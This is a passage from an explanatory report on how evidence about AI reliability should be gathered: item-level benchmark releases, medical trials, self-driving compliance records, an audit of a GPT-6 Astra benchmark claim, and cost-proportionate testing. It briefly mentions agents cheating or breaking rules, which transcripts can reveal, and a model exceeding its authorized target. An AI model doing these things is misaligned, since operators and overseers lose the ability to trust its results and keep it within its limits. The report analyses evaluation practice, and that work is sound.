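These changes would show whether an agent's failures are random and how severe they can be, but not how many of those failures a particular company's clerks would catch. NIST said in advance that it did not plan to publish the comments, and its December list shows no reply to this comment. The Network, which includes the United States, does cite the Princeton study as further reading on agent reliability, a topic its own guide leaves out.

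Other NIST work goes beyond benchmarks. In a March report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, based on three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) noted repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an August draft, describes a four-stage method for organizations to design their own assessments of real-world impact. Both are relevant to claims 3 to 5, but the report mostly identifies gaps, and the framework was still open for comment in October.

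### Publishing the result for every item

An outsider who sees only an average can check very little. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should normally publish each item with the test conditions, the model's response and that response's score. Every benchmark run already produces these records, but evaluators routinely discard them after calculating the average. The researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, to show that sharing the records is feasible.

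In one analysis, the researchers looked at about 1,000 simple deduction questions. A typical question states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the questions by which models tended to get them right. One group contained all 240 questions with the answer "sheep", and another contained nearly all those with the answer "wolf". If the questions measured only deduction, the animal in the answer should not matter. Some models may simply have been choosing an animal that people commonly fear.

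Results for each question can also point to faulty answer keys. On a few questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, models that did well on the rest of the test did worse than weaker models. The answers in the key may be right, but somebody should check them.

One objection to publishing benchmark items is that they end up in training data. The paper argues that developers can filter out items more easily when they know what the items are, and that benchmark owners can hold some back, restrict access or delay publication. But filtering helps only if developers do it, and after a long delay the data may describe a model that few people still use.

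Confidentiality is a separate problem. Transcripts, the full records of what an agent did, may contain personal data or a company's internal rules. But the Princeton researchers consider them a prerequisite for judging safety, because a final mark does not show whether an agent charged a customer the wrong amount along the way. A benchmark's owner can choose how much to release:

| Released | What outsiders can check | Main cost |
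|---|---|---|
| The mark for each item, with its topic and group | Confidence intervals, comparisons between models, accuracy on another mix of tasks | Developers who kept the responses may work out some answers |
| Transcripts | Cheating, broken rules, the severity of mistakes | They may reveal items and private data |
| Items and answer key | Faulty questions, and what the test really measures | Contamination of later tests |

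For most hidden tests, a sensible default is to publish the marks immediately and let independent inspectors see the rest. This takes little extra work, since the evaluator only has to convert, check and upload existing results.

### Simulated patients and a screening trial

Two medical studies from 2026 show the difference between a benchmark and a trial in actual use. In October, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reports that on very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

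This is a more realistic test than a written exam, because the system has to decide what to find out. The result is good evidence that MAI-DxO diagnoses simulated cases better than these physicians did under the same conditions. But no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the study couldn't measure how many of the system's mistakes a doctor would catch, or how much harm the rest would do.

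The Swedish mammography trial that Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January could measure some of this. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support for the radiologists. They also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Some of these tumors grow only after the screening, but the screening missed the others, and nobody noticed the error at the time.

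Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it found 73.8%. AI support did not increase false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the two groups were equal in size, these figures imply that screening with AI found about 29% more cancers. Most of the extra cancers would not have been found before the next screening. Earlier treatment may have helped some of the women with these cancers, while others may have had tumors that would never have harmed them.

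The trial supports claims 3 and 4 for the whole screening process, including the radiologists. It also bears on claim 5 because a missed cancer is a serious harm, but only longer follow-up could show whether fewer women die. Evidence like the trial's takes years to collect because researchers have to wait until the next screening is due.

### When operating records count as evidence

Once a system is in use, its operator collects logs, complaints and incident reports. These records describe real tasks, but the operator often collects them for purposes other than measuring performance. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in self-driving cars.

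California had companies report how far their test cars drove and how often the automated driving was disengaged, for instance because a safety driver took over. A company that tests on quiet roads may report fewer disengagements than one that tests in a busy city, even if its software is worse. A federal database collects crash reports, which may be incomplete or duplicated and don't include the distance driven. A fleet with 20 crashes in ten million miles has twice as many crashes as one with 10 in a million miles, but only a fifth of the crash rate.

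A study of Waymo's driverless cars compared their crash rate over 7.14 million miles with benchmarks for human drivers. The comparison is fair only if the human benchmarks come from similar roads and conditions. The distance is also far too short to compare deaths. The US rate is roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse.

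Lin and colleagues identify five possible mismatches between records and claims, all of which could affect the expense assistant:

| Mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| What the records measure | Complaints count the errors that employees noticed, not all errors |
| Exposure | Thirty complaints mean little without the number of claims |
| Conditions | A record from domestic trips does not cover foreign ones |
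| How people collect the data | An office with an easy complaint form appears to have more errors |
| Who controls the data | The vendor decides which complaints count as errors |

The researchers propose that evaluators settle these points in an "evaluation contract" before using the records to compare systems. Operators need to plan this before deployment because they can't recover information that nobody logged. The proposal is conceptual, and the researchers have not tested it. They also acknowledge that the company that runs a system usually has both the best data about it and the strongest interest in a good result, a conflict that no contract removes. Waymo's involvement made the study of its cars possible, but it is also a reason for outsiders to repeat the analysis.

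Incident records are better at disproving claims than at supporting them. One confirmed case of an assistant paying a fraudster shows that its safeguards don't always work, but a year without reports may mean only that nobody looked for incidents.

### An audit of one announcement

In September 2026, OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of games without stated rules. ARC Prize has published most of the details that a reader needs to interpret the score:

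| Point | What is public | What a reliability claim would still need |
|---|---|---|
| System | GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, with its developer's memory features | Results in the customer's own software |
| Tasks | Games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished | Tasks from the job in question |
| Meaning of the score | Efficiency compared with a human baseline | A success rate |
| Choice of result | The highest of six, which ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% | A setting chosen before the test |
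| Repetition | One run at each setting | Several runs at the chosen setting |
| Undetected errors and their cost | The games don't measure either | Trials with reviewers, and records of losses |

The score fully supports claim 1 for this setup and gives some support to claim 2. No game can score above 100%, so an average of 99.9% leaves little room for a bad result. If there were 50 games (an invented number), the shortfalls would total 5 percentage points, so no game could have scored below 95%. But even 50 successes out of 50 would be compatible with failure on up to about 6% of similar games.

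The score therefore supports, at most, the claim that GPT-6 Astra, with its developer's memory features, can play unfamiliar games of this kind about as efficiently as the human baseline. For a company that needs an expense assistant, that is only a reason to try the model.

The same post also reports that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorized target. This is closer to a reliability claim because it concerns a harmful kind of failure. To interpret "never", a reader needs to know how many runs there were and which safeguards were on. For example, after 30 runs without a violation, the true violation rate could still be almost 10%.

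### How much evidence is worth paying for

A small company could reasonably object that it can't afford random samples, planted errors and field trials for every tool. The Network itself leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money should put first. The answer depends on how much the system does without supervision and how much its errors can cost:

| Use | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|
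| Suggesting films | A published score and a short trial |
| Drafting expense decisions for clerks | A random sample of real claims, and a test of the clerks with planted errors |
| Paying expense claims up to a fixed limit | A larger sample, a test of the limit, and regular checks of paid claims |
| Work in which one error could kill someone | A trial that measures real outcomes, independent safeguards and continuous monitoring |

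The Princeton comment notes that aircraft systems already have to meet different reliability targets depending on the consequences of a failure.

The cost of a test is often easy to compare with the losses it might prevent. If an accountant who costs $60 an hour needs ten minutes to check a claim, checking 400 claims costs $4,000. That is too much for the hypothetical System A, whose errors cost only $1,000 in 10,000 claims. For System B, whose errors cost $30,000, the test is worth its cost if it leads to changes that prevent about a seventh of those losses. The company won't know these totals in advance, but it knows who checks the work and the system's payment limit.

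Developers and operators can also divide the work. A developer can establish claims 1 and 2 once for all its customers, while each operator tests only its own tasks, reviewers and safeguards. An operator who can't afford those tests can give the system less freedom instead, for example by lowering the payment limit.

The company can then give the assistant more freedom as evidence accumulates. At first, clerks check every claim and record the assistant's draft, its confidence and their own decision. A second person must recheck some of the claims the clerks approved, to find errors they missed. If 3,000 randomly chosen hotel claims contain no serious error, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 0.1%, and the assistant could start paying hotel claims on its own. Dinner claims would still go to a clerk, since a good record on hotel bills is no evidence that the assistant can recognize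 a business meeting.
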